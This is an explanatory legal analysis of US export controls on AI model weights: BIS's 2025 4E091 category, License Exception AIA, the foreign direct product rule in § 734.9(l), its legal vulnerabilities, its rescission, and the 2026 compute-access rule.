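Laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and letting them handle covered weights inside the United States would normally be a deemed export. In § 742.6(a)(13), BIS waived the licence requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered in a listed destination, or whose ultimate parent was. The waiver also covered deemed reexports, so a French company could give a Moroccan engineer access in Paris. It did not exclude citizens of D:5 countries, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a US laboratory could work with the weights without a licence under this provision.

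BIS described the waiver in the preamble as covering anyone "employed by" such a company, but the regulation itself was narrower. A visiting researcher or short-term contractor might not have qualified. The waiver also lifted only the regional stability control, the basis for the worldwide licence requirement. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian employee may still have needed a licence.

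Cloud providers had a different problem. Suppose the US subsidiary of a Brazilian company rents chips in Virginia and trains a covered model. Handing over the finished weights is not an export, because both companies are in the United States, but the subsidiary could then quickly send them to Brazil.

To address this, BIS added red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter should look into before going ahead, and is not itself a licence requirement. Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped to train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence where one was required, or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise have aided and abetted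 a violation.

A provider can't count the operations in a customer's training run as easily as the customer can, but it knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips take about three months to reach 10^26. A provider would notice an order of that size. It would have much more trouble spotting a small model that was covered only because of the closed model it had learned from.

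Providers that had become validated end users faced a stricter rule. Without BIS authorisation, they could not train a covered model outside the listed destinations, or anywhere for a customer based outside them. They could fine-tune an existing covered model, using up to 25 percent as many operations as its original training did.

BIS placed "no new restrictions" on access through applications and APIs, partly so that the rest of the world could keep using the models. Existing restrictions, such as those on weapons programmes, still applied. BIS told validated end users that it would prohibit API access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the opposite approach.

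### Three data centres

Suppose a US laboratory wants to put covered weights on its own server in Germany. It can use AIA for the upload because the recipient is the laboratory itself, or a German subsidiary with a US parent, and Germany is outside D:5. From January 2026 the facility has to meet the three security paragraphs. If the laboratory rents space there, the landlord's physical security, such as guards and windows, matters too. German engineers on the laboratory's permanent staff can work on the weights without a licence, and customers can use the model through an API without one. If the building fails its annual assessment, the laboratory has to apply for a licence, and its best argument is the presumption of approval in the preamble.

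A German company that wants to keep the weights in its own data centre in Brazil can also use AIA, provided its ultimate parent is in a listed destination. Brazil is not on the list, but the exception only requires the company to be outside Macau and D:5. The practical difficulty is bringing the site up to US federal standards and finding a recognised assessor to inspect it every year. If the company can't meet these requirements and applies for a licence, it should cite the regulation, under which the presumption of denial doesn't apply because its headquarters are in Germany. Officials who followed the preamble would have presumed denial because the destination is Brazil. Giving a Brazilian customer a copy of the weights to run itself is an in-country transfer to a new end user, and the presumption of denial applies because of where the customer is headquartered.

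A Brazilian company with a data centre next door can't use AIA, even if its security is better than the German company's. It needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. BIS published no list of measures that would overcome the presumption, so the company could spend heavily on security and still not know its chances of getting a licence. Moving the weights to a subsidiary in Germany would not help, because the ultimate parent would still be in Brazil.

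The Brazilian company could, however, use the model through an API without a licence under the rule. It might also host the weights for someone else. If a US laboratory put its own locked, dedicated machines in the Brazilian company's building, the laboratory would arguably be the recipient, and AIA contains no test of who owns the building. The facility would have to meet the security conditions, and the Brazilian staff could not have access to the weights. BIS was stricter with validated end users, which could store covered weights in a country like Brazil only in facilities that companies from listed destinations owned or operated.

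## How could US law claim weights trained in another country?

The 2025 rule covered weights outside the United States on two grounds. Weights trained in the United States remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when they go abroad because they are of US origin, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had jurisdiction over them. But weights that a French company trains in Paris have no US origin and may never pass through an American server. To cover them, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), under which it claimed jurisdiction based on the chips used to produce the weights.

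A court could have struck down § 734.9(l) without affecting the controls on US-trained weights. BIS would have lost jurisdiction over models that foreign companies trained abroad, and arguably over those that American laboratories trained abroad. Covering the American laboratories' models may have been the best practical reason for the provision. BIS expected US developers to need large clusters of chips in other countries, and without the provision a laboratory could have tried to avoid the control by training its next model there.

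### The wording of § 734.9(l)

Weights trained abroad were subject to the EAR if they met all of these conditions:

- They came under 4E091.
- A "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States had produced them.
- That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and came under one of nine listed ECCNs, which cover advanced chips and the computers and other equipment that contain them.
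- They were "destined to any location worldwide".

The condition about destination excludes nothing, as ArentFox Schiff noted. The condition about chips matters most. BIS said it would consider chips, servers and similar equipment "major components" of a plant, and called them "critical to producing model weights". The main entry for chips, 3A090, depends on a performance score that BIS calculates from a chip's speed and numerical precision. It covers any processor that scores 4,800 or more and none that scores below 1,600. It may cover processors that score in between, depending on their performance per unit of area.

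A developer could not remove foreign-trained weights from the category by fine-tuning or quantizing them on unlisted chips, because BIS confirmed that the note on fine-tuning and quantization applies there too. The reverse case is less clear. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on unlisted chips and then fine-tunes it for a week on Nvidia servers in Norway. BIS could have claimed the weights, because the servers produced the final version and § 734.9(l) sets no minimum share of the training that they must perform. The laboratory would reply that the model already worked before the fine-tuning.

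BIS pointed out that jurisdiction alone does not create a licence requirement, but that made little difference here because 4E091 had a worldwide one.

The provision also appears to contain a drafting error. For the licensing policy, it cites § 742.6(b)(10), the policy for chips, which includes national quotas measured in chip performance that can't be applied to model weights. BIS presumably meant to cite the policy for all other 4E091 weights, because it gave foreign-trained weights that same policy in the preamble.

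### From chip-making tools to weights

BIS needed two foreign direct product rules to reach a model in Paris, one for the chips and one for the weights:

1. An American company develops technology or software for making chips.
2. A manufacturer uses it to build equipment, and a chip factory in Taiwan installs the equipment.
3. The factory makes an advanced chip. Under § 734.9(h), the rule for advanced computing items, the chip is subject to the EAR because essential equipment in the factory is a direct product of US technology.
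4. A laboratory installs thousands of these chips in a French data centre. Under § 734.9(l), the chips are major components of a plant.
5. The laboratory trains a model, and its weights are subject to the EAR because that plant produced them.

This chain depends on a change that the same 2025 rule made to § 734.9(h), the chip rule. That section had applied mainly to chips going to certain countries of concern, so it generally did not cover a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to France. BIS replaced the list of countries with the word "worldwide". Without that change, Taiwanese-made chips in a French data centre might not have been "subject to the EAR", and § 734.9(l) would then not have covered weights trained on them. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide version for chips when it removed 4E091 in November 2026, so such chips can still be subject to the EAR.

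The words "destined to" in § 734.9(h) leave unclear whether the change applied to chips already in place. A French laboratory could have argued that chips delivered in 2023 had reached their destination under the old rule and never came under the EAR.

BIS gave two main reasons for claiming foreign weights. First, the risk that a terrorist group or hostile army could misuse a model applied "with equal force" wherever the developer had trained it. Second, BIS believed that training a model of this size required advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology, so it reasoned that US technology would be contributing to any harm if someone diverted the model.

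### How BIS got from factories to data centres

The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. *Out of Control* (Teter 2026), a law journal comment critical of the rules' growth, describes how regulators used them for military items and satellites for about sixty years. Teter breaks each rule down into what the foreign product is, what went into making it, and where or to whom it is going, and the early rules limited all three.

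| Rule | Foreign product | What went into making it | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security (long-standing version) | Items controlled for national security reasons | Controlled US technology, or a plant built with it | Certain countries of concern |
| Entity List (2020) | Almost anything | Specified US technology or software, or a plant built with it | Huawei and other listed companies |
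| Advanced computing (2022) | Listed chips, computers and related technology | Specified US technology or software, or a plant built with it | Certain countries, then worldwide from 2025 |
| Model weights (2025) | Weights under 4E091 | Listed chips or servers subject to the EAR | Worldwide |

BIS took the biggest step in 2020, when it set out to cut off the Chinese company Huawei. It dropped the limit on the type of product, so even an ordinary consumer item could need a licence if Huawei was the buyer and the factory's equipment was a direct product of controlled technology. Teter gives the example of the hard drive maker Seagate, which used such machines in Singapore to coat the surfaces of its drives. The drives were only EAR99, and Seagate had needed no special permission to send the machines to Singapore, but selling the drives to Huawei without a licence still broke the rules. Seagate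 settled in 2023 for a penalty of about $300 million, so no court ruled on the legal theory.

In October 2022 BIS issued a rule on advanced chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. This time BIS limited the covered products to listed chips and related items. It later added more rules of this type, including in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), published in December 2024. By 2026 Teter counted nine such rules.

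Extending the foreign direct product rules to model weights was a smaller step than it may seem, because officials had long applied these rules to intangible products. For example, the rule for advanced chips already covered some of the technology for developing and producing them, as well as the chips themselves.

In the November 2024 version of § 734.9, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign plant mattered only if it was "itself" a direct product of specified technology or software. The new part of the rule for weights was that BIS dropped this requirement. The chips only had to be on the list and subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for any reason, so chips made in Arizona would qualify as well as chips made in Taiwan.

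A data centre is also a much more general kind of plant than a chip factory. It can train a language model, render a film or forecast the weather, and the resulting weights, film and forecast are all products of the plant in the same sense. BIS claimed only the weights, but the same reasoning would apply to any other file that officials chose to add.

### A French laboratory with Nvidia chips

Suppose a French company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips near Paris, and no exclusion applies. The chips are on the list and are subject to the EAR under the worldwide version of § 734.9(h). The weights are therefore subject to the EAR as soon as they exist, even though nobody involved in training them is American.

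At first the company could carry on as before, running the model on its own servers for customers anywhere and letting its permanent staff work on the weights, just as an American laboratory could.

The obligations start when the company transfers a copy of the weights. Sending them to its own server in Germany is a reexport. France is a listed destination, so the company could use licence exception AIA if the German site met the US security conditions. Selling a copy to a customer in Brazil would require a US licence, and the application would face a presumption of denial.

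The rule would probably have annoyed the French government most by covering transfers within France. If the company gave the French defence ministry a copy of its French model, that would be an in-country transfer to a new end user. The transfer would have qualified for licence exception AIA only if the ministry's data centre met FedRAMP High and the other US security conditions, and passed an annual check whose results BIS could see. Otherwise, the company would have needed a US licence.

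### A laboratory with only Chinese chips

Weights trained without Nvidia chips can still fall under § 734.9(l), because the test depends on how the chips were made, not on who sold them. If a Chinese chip is powerful enough for the list and its manufacturer used the specified US technology, software or equipment, the chip can be subject to the EAR, and so can any covered weights trained on it.

BIS has applied similar reasoning to chips. In May 2025, it warned that using Chinese advanced chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risks breaking US export controls, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The warning implies that BIS believed at least some of those chips were subject to the EAR. On the same day, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule that contained § 734.9(l).

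If a Chinese manufacturer manages to make an advanced chip without any of the specified US inputs, a laboratory could use such chips to train a closed model with 10^27 operations, and § 734.9(l) would not apply, however dangerous the model was. It would also not apply if the laboratory used a very large number of processors scoring below 1,600, although that would be slow and expensive.

Many clusters would fall in between. If a laboratory used Chinese chips for 95 per cent of a training run and Nvidia chips for the rest, BIS could argue that the Nvidia servers were a major component of the plant. The usual definition of a major component is equipment "essential" to production, including testing equipment, and BIS used a version of it in *General Prohibition No. 3*, its 2020 guidance on the Huawei rule. It is debatable whether five per cent of a cluster is essential, since the laboratory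 could have trained for a few more days without it.

In any of these cases, proving that § 734.9(l) applied would require evidence about the equipment in a Chinese factory and the chips in a Chinese data centre. The provision was therefore easiest to apply to companies in friendly countries that bought from Nvidia and kept good records, but BIS was more worried about other companies.

### A US model fine-tuned abroad on other chips

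Suppose an American laboratory lawfully sends covered weights to a company in Osaka, which fine-tunes them on chips outside the EAR. Section 734.9(l) does not clearly apply to the fine-tuned weights, because its note on further training covers only weights first produced abroad. BIS would have to rely on the US origin of the original model.

BIS could easily show that the unmodified copy is a US-origin item. It could argue that the fine-tuned version is also a US-origin item that the company has merely modified. The company could reply that fine-tuning changed nearly every number in the file, at least slightly, and that the result is a new Japanese item. BIS would probably win if the fine-tuning was brief, because the model's abilities would still come mostly from the original training.

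Even if the Japanese company won, it would face the limit on controlled US content, which is usually 25 per cent of the value. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies this limit to foreign technology commingled with US technology. If the US weights were worth $100 million and the finished model $120 million, the US share would be 83 per cent. If further training raised the model's value to $500 million, the share would fall to 20 per cent and the model might be free of US controls. Weights usually have no market price, so both sides could easily dispute these figures.

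Distillation leaves a larger gap. A foreign laboratory could train a new model from scratch on the unpublished answers of a closed American model, using only chips that are not subject to the EAR. Under the counting rules for synthetic data, the new model might well meet the 4E091 definition. But meeting the definition does not make an item subject to the EAR, and the test in § 734.9(l) depends only on the hardware. Because the new model contains no US weights and no listed chip produced it, BIS had no obvious way to claim jurisdiction over it.

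### Is a data centre really a plant?

In the EAR, "direct product" means the immediate product of technology or software. A chip is neither, so BIS could not easily have called weights the direct product of a chip, and it used the wording about plants instead. Although "direct product" appears in the title of § 734.9, § 734.9(l) does not require weights to be one.

Calling a data centre a plant is harder to justify. The EAR defines "production" as covering stages such as manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance, and treats earlier design work as "development". Training a model looks rather like development. A developer trains a model once and then copies the file. The copies are the closest thing to a factory's output, and any computer can make them.

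BIS could reply that training creates the valuable item and that the chips perform that step, which seems a fair description. BIS can also redefine "plant" and "production", since they are terms in its own regulations. If a court had rejected the wording of § 734.9(l), BIS could have issued a new version that mentioned data centres explicitly. The objection is therefore a poor one against the policy, even though it is a good one against this text.

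Teter objects more broadly that these rules work by "contamination". Controlled technology brings the machine made with it under US control, the machine does the same to its products, and the reasoning sets no limit on how far this extends. The objection applies to weights with some force, because the chain is longer than in most earlier cases and the chips are only one ingredient. French engineers, for example, may have collected the data, invented the training method and written the code, so the hardware seems a weak basis for US control of the weights.

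But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because a novelist can easily use a different laptop, while in early 2025 a developer had few ways of reaching 10^26 operations without chips that depended on US technology. BIS also defined the covered product far more narrowly than it had in the Huawei rule. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim described the exemptions for weights as "broad" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the rule. A defender of § 734.9(l) can therefore accept that the chain from US technology to the weights is long, and reply that BIS applied the rule only to a small group of models it had identified as dangerous.

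A defender could add that the United States is entitled to refuse to sell advanced chips at all, so it can also sell them on the condition that buyers follow US rules for what they make. This is the most natural justification, but it doesn't fit the text very well, because a condition of sale binds the buyer who accepts it. Section 734.9(l) didn't exempt chips that buyers had paid for before it existed, and it applied to everyone who later received the weights, including people who had never bought a chip.

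### Did Congress authorise it?

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether by Americans or foreigners, of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Act clearly applies abroad, but this wording does not specify which foreign items are subject to US jurisdiction.

Teter argues that Congress gave BIS power over items already within US jurisdiction but no power to add others. On that reading, BIS could not bring French weights under US law by declaring them subject to it in a regulation. In a law review article, Cremean (2026) reads the act more broadly, arguing that § 4817(b), which concerns emerging and foundational technologies, lets regulators extend export jurisdiction into foreign countries, though economic considerations restrain that power.

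The long history of foreign direct product rules supports BIS's authority to issue them. They were nearly sixty years old when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and Congress could easily have abolished them if it had wanted to. That history is weaker support for § 734.9(l). The rules Congress knew about at the time were mostly narrow and covered things like military equipment, so its silence is weak evidence that it approved of US jurisdiction over whatever a foreign computer calculates.

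Both sides can also quote the act's policy statements. Congress wrote that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, and that officials should consider the effect on American technological leadership. A critic would say that claiming jurisdiction over foreign models worldwide drives customers away from American chips. BIS defended the rule by citing the act's instruction to focus on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat, and described the rule's threshold and exceptions as the tailoring Congress had asked for.

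### What a court would review

Exporters can't challenge these rules as companies challenge most federal regulations, because Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule, and largely from the ordinary grounds for judicial review. That leaves an ultra vires claim, an argument that officials exceeded the powers their statute gives them. According to Teter, the claimant must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. In a 2022 case that FedEx brought over export controls, the federal appeals court in Washington compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

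The same court decided a more relevant case that year. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, asked for a preliminary order against its placement on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign companies, over alleged human rights abuses. The judges read ECRA broadly, relying on a clause that permits any other action necessary to carry out the act if no other law prohibits it. Teter considers this a poor reading and argues that courts could limit it to human rights cases. But BIS cited the same clause as part of its authority for the 2025 rule, so the decision would have helped the agency.

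An ultra vires claim against § 734.9(l) would therefore probably have failed. The phrase about items subject to US jurisdiction is the closest the act comes to a prohibition, and it is too vague to be a clear one. Teter also discusses the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without some guiding principle. US courts very rarely strike down statutes on this ground.

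A company would have a better chance in court after BIS had penalised it, because ECRA allows judicial review of civil penalties. The company could then argue that its weights were never subject to the EAR. The court would have to consider the facts of the case, such as which chips the company had used, and might hesitate to approve a large fine on the theory that a data centre is a plant. Few companies would want to test this, and Seagate chose to pay its penalty.

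### What other governments could object to

International law normally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its nationals, and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. None of these clearly covers a French company that sends weights trained in France to Brazil. The United States relies mainly on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when it is "directed against" the state's security. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency.

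Teter mainly criticizes rules like the Huawei one, which can cover robot vacuum cleaners and old laptops. Teter expects more deference under international law for rules that identify specific items as security threats, even if those rules apply to many users. Section 734.9(l) is such a rule. A tribunal might well defer to it, but that seems too generous to BIS. A French company that sells a model to a Brazilian bank is not directing anything against the United States. BIS was worried about what a thief might later do with the bank's copy, and that risk is several steps removed from the sale.

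Trade agreements usually have an exception for measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia accepted that states mostly define these interests for themselves, but required them to act in good faith and not relabel trade interests as security. BIS was slightly vulnerable to that accusation because the rule's preamble listed maintaining US leadership in the global AI industry as one of its aims, which a foreign government could call a commercial motive. BIS would answer that Congress treats technological leadership as part of national security.

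Such a dispute would probably never reach a binding judgment. The United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so a losing state can stall a decision there indefinitely by appealing.

Allied governments have objected to this kind of claim before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned manufacturer to deliver its goods. The administration lifted the restrictions within months. Allies also protested against the AI rule in 2025, but they objected to its overall effect, and it is hard to know how much the claim to foreign weights contributed.

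Other countries could use the same theory. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips. If supplying essential equipment is enough to establish jurisdiction, the Netherlands could claim those chips and the weights that anyone trains on them, including those of every leading American model.

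## Why was the category withdrawn, and how are weights classified now?

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule that created 4E091. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule and that its head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, had told officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for eighteen more months, until BIS deleted it in a rule that was mostly about chips. BIS did not mention weights in either announcement.

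### Complaints about chips and complaints about weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised one regulation to formalise the rescission and another to replace the rule.

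The diplomatic complaint applies to weights in principle, because the same list of 18 partners determined who could buy chips freely and who could receive weights under License Exception AIA. But an ally that resented its ranking was probably concerned about chips, since the chip quotas affected data centres that governments already wanted to build, while the weights category covered almost no models in early 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that US partners and allies protested the impact of the rule as a whole, but does not say that any of them objected to the control on weights.

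American critics also had hardware in mind. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, they argued that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken US companies' market position, leaving a gap for foreign competitors to fill. This is a serious argument about chips, since a buyer who can't get Nvidia's may turn to Huawei's, but it is weaker for weights. A Brazilian bank that couldn't have its own copy of a closed American model could still use the model through a programming interface, and developers of closed models have little reason to hand out copies. The more likely commercial cost was bringing a laboratory's own foreign servers up to the US security standard.

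Gayed (2026) attacked the weights control directly in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. Gayed called the control "central-planning overreach" that drove allied governments towards non-US hardware suppliers. The control did create some incentive to switch, because § 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights, did not apply to models trained on chips outside US jurisdiction. But this incentive mattered only to someone planning a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and Gayed gives no example of a government that changed suppliers because of it.

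The AI industry was also divided over the rule. Several prominent technology firms had publicly criticised the chip restrictions, while other AI companies had supported the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's alert *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

### The case for keeping the control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had invited public comments when it issued the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed two weeks before the compliance date, urged BIS to keep the rule and not to pause it for changes, arguing that Chinese firms would use any delay to stockpile chips. Nearly the whole comment is about chips. On weights, Anthropic recommended only that the government "implement appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", even though BIS had just done so, and it did not discuss the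 10^26 threshold, the licensing policy or the security conditions. The company had a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese rivals' access to chips. Its support for restricting weights is a little more persuasive, because that control would have burdened Anthropic itself.

Some of Anthropic's evidence about chips also supports a control on weights, because a laboratory gains more from stolen weights the further it has fallen behind. The company cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, since late 2021, American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold each year and Chinese laboratories about threefold. If that continued for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by a factor of (5/3)^3, or about 4.6.

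The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made this argument explicitly in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*. The comment called theft of weights a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries, and made securing important models stored abroad one of its three objectives for a replacement rule. This is probably the best argument for something like 4E091, because the argument gets stronger as chip controls tighten. But it is an argument for data centre security, and a licence requirement helps only as far as it makes hosts protect their copies. The argument would also apply to the original copy of the weights in California, which the 2025 rule did not protect.

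The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had also asked BIS to limit access to both chips and weights for countries that host Chinese military bases. It made the request in a letter before the rule came out, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the framework. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November 2026 rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but mentioned only chips.

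### Eighteen months of unenforced law

At first nobody outside the government could tell whether the weights control would survive. Morrison Foerster noted in May 2025 that BIS had not addressed the control's status and that it might return in another form. BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule, according to an entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026, but the rule it published that November had a different title.

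Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release BIS had used to set the rule aside was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to disapprove it, and BIS had not sent the press release.

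The Commerce Department argued that it did not, because the press release was only the first step towards a formal rescission and the order to enforcement staff was a matter of internal discretion. Commerce had published two versions of the release, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, accepted the argument about the press release. BIS had not yet rescinded the 2025 rule, so there was no rescission to review and the rule remained legally in effect.

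GAO rejected the second half of Commerce's argument. The order not to enforce was final and applied to everyone, and GAO concluded that it was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. In one comparison, GAO cited a Department of Education policy that gave student loan borrowers a year without the usual penalties for missing payments. It had treated that policy as only a change in enforcement because the debts stayed due and interest kept accruing, whereas BIS had suspended the duties themselves. Commerce also weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

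This seems right as a reading of the Congressional Review Act, but GAO advises Congress and could not make BIS enforce anything. The Senate printed the decision in its record on 18 May (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). Congress could in theory have passed a resolution against the non-enforcement policy, though President Trump could have vetoed it.

The decision was awkward for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule, including transfers of covered weights, because the time limit for penalties under the Export Control Reform Act is five years. For example, a laboratory that sent covered weights to a Brazilian company without a licence in September 2025 would have broken the rule as written, and a later administration could in principle seek a penalty until September 2030. The deletion of 4E091 may not help the laboratory, since officials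 normally judge a violation by the law in force at the time. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, under which someone who later dealt with that copy while knowing its history might commit a further violation.

The actual risk was probably small, because the official in charge of enforcement had publicly told his staff not to enforce the rule, and a court would be reluctant to punish a company for relying on that instruction. A cautious laboratory could also have easily reduced the risk by using License Exception AIA wherever the recipient qualified, particularly before the security conditions took effect in January 2026.

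### What BIS deleted and what it kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS described the removal of category 4E091 as formalising the rescission it had announced in May 2025. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so supporters of a weights control can ask for its return.

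Gayed lists the deletions, and Morrison Foerster describes the two main survivors:

| Provision | What it did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4E091 | Defined the covered weights | Deleted |
| Weights provision in § 742.6 | Required a licence worldwide | Deleted |
| § 734.9(l) | Claimed weights trained abroad on listed chips | Deleted |
| License Exception AIA, § 740.27 | Let qualifying companies skip the licence | Deleted |
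| Red flag 28 | Warned cloud providers about customers training covered models | Deleted |
| Data centre programme, § 748.15 | Approved data centre operators in advance | Deleted |
| § 734.9(h), worldwide version | Claims foreign-made advanced chips | Kept |
| License Exception ACM | Eases trade within the chip manufacturing chain | Kept |

These deletions ended the security conditions for hosts of weights, which had applied through License Exception AIA and the data centre programme. US export rules therefore no longer require a laboratory that puts its weights on a server in Tokyo to meet FedRAMP High, limit outgoing data or vet the staff. The laboratory may still do so for its own reasons or because a customer insists.

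The survival of § 734.9(h) matters more for weights than License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), which has little to do with them. BIS had reached foreign weights in two steps, by claiming jurisdiction over the chips and then over the weights trained on them. It dropped the second step but still claims jurisdiction over the chips under § 734.9(h). A French company's model trained on Nvidia chips is therefore no longer subject to the EAR merely because it was trained on those chips.

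### Why control moved to computing power

BIS wanted to close a loophole in its chip controls. It had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to companies based in China and other Country Group D:5 countries, but those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't import the chips could therefore train a model on them in another country without anyone exporting anything to China.

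The 2026 rule requires a licence for chips that will give such a company a "significant" volume of computing power. BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the score it already used for individual chips, added up across a data centre. That equals 2,500 chips that each score 4,800, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision and full speed. A customer who got 40 per cent of that speed would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in 4E091. The new control therefore applies to much less computing power than is needed to train a leading model in a reasonable time. BIS was also concerned about the running of models for purposes such as designing weapons and cyber-espionage.

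Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and anyone who wants to train or run any large model needs them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called control of computing the most promising way to steer who benefits from AI, but also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to secure weights. Controlling chips may also have been more attractive politically, because 4E091 required American laboratories to get permission for their own exports, even to Germany, while the 2026 rule falls mostly on chip sellers, foreign data centres and their Chinese customers. In its press release, BIS stressed its commitment to global adoption of American technology and added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

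But controlling computing power does not fully replace a control on weights. Two terabytes of weights fit into the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, a hundredth of the 2,500 in the example above. A cluster that small could serve a team of hackers or a weapons laboratory, though not millions of customers. Limits on computing power affect how many copies an adversary can run and how quickly it can train a rival model, but they do little to stop it from running one stolen copy.

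BIS probably removed 4E091 because it was scrapping an unpopular rule about chips, not because officials had concluded that weights were harmless. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models suggests that the administration was willing to control models when it saw a reason.

### Classifying a set of weights today

A laboratory's first question is still whether its weights are subject to the EAR. Weights trained in the United States generally still are, unless they have been published. Weights trained abroad now usually are not, unless they enter the United States or contain enough controlled US content.

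Even that last condition has lost most of its effect, because US content generally counts as controlled only if it would need a licence for the destination. In the earlier example of a Japanese company that fine-tunes an American model, US content made up 83 per cent of the value. If the original weights need no licence for Brazil, none of that content counts as controlled when the company sells the model there.

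A foreign laboratory has more reason for caution if its customer is Huawei. The 2020 foreign direct product rule for Huawei and certain other listed companies covers almost any type of product. If BIS is right that a data centre is a plant and Nvidia chips are its major components, a French laboratory might need a US licence before giving Huawei a copy of a model trained on those chips. This depends on the same strained reading of "plant" as § 734.9(l) did, but no rule now expressly applies that reading to weights.

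The next step is to decide whether the weights are software or technology. BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. It defines technology as information necessary for purposes such as the development, production or use of an item. A file of weights alone contains numbers but no instructions, so it fits the definition of technology better, and BIS classified weights that way in 2025. But weights packaged with the code to run them behave like ordinary software. Now that 4E091 has been withdrawn, no entry establishes whether weights in general are software or technology.

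The distinction affects foreign employees, because the deemed export rule applies to technology and source code but not to compiled software. It makes no practical difference for a model that needs no licence for the employee's country, but it could matter a great deal for a specialised model that comes under a listed ECCN.

General-purpose models probably come under none. Steptoe described the 2025 rule as the first export control on model weights, so deleting it returns weights to the position they were in before, with no entry of their own. A specialised model may be different. These are the entries that a careful exporter would check:

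- 4D004 and part of 4E001 cover software and technology for intrusion software, which defeats a computer's protections. A general model that can write malicious code is not "specially designed" for hacking in the way 4D004 requires, but a version fine-tuned to control attacks might be.
- 3E001 covers technology for making certain chips. If a manufacturer trains a model on its controlled process data and the model can reproduce that data, sending the weights abroad might release the technology.
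- 5D002 covers encryption software. Weights don't normally encrypt anything, but the program that delivers them may.

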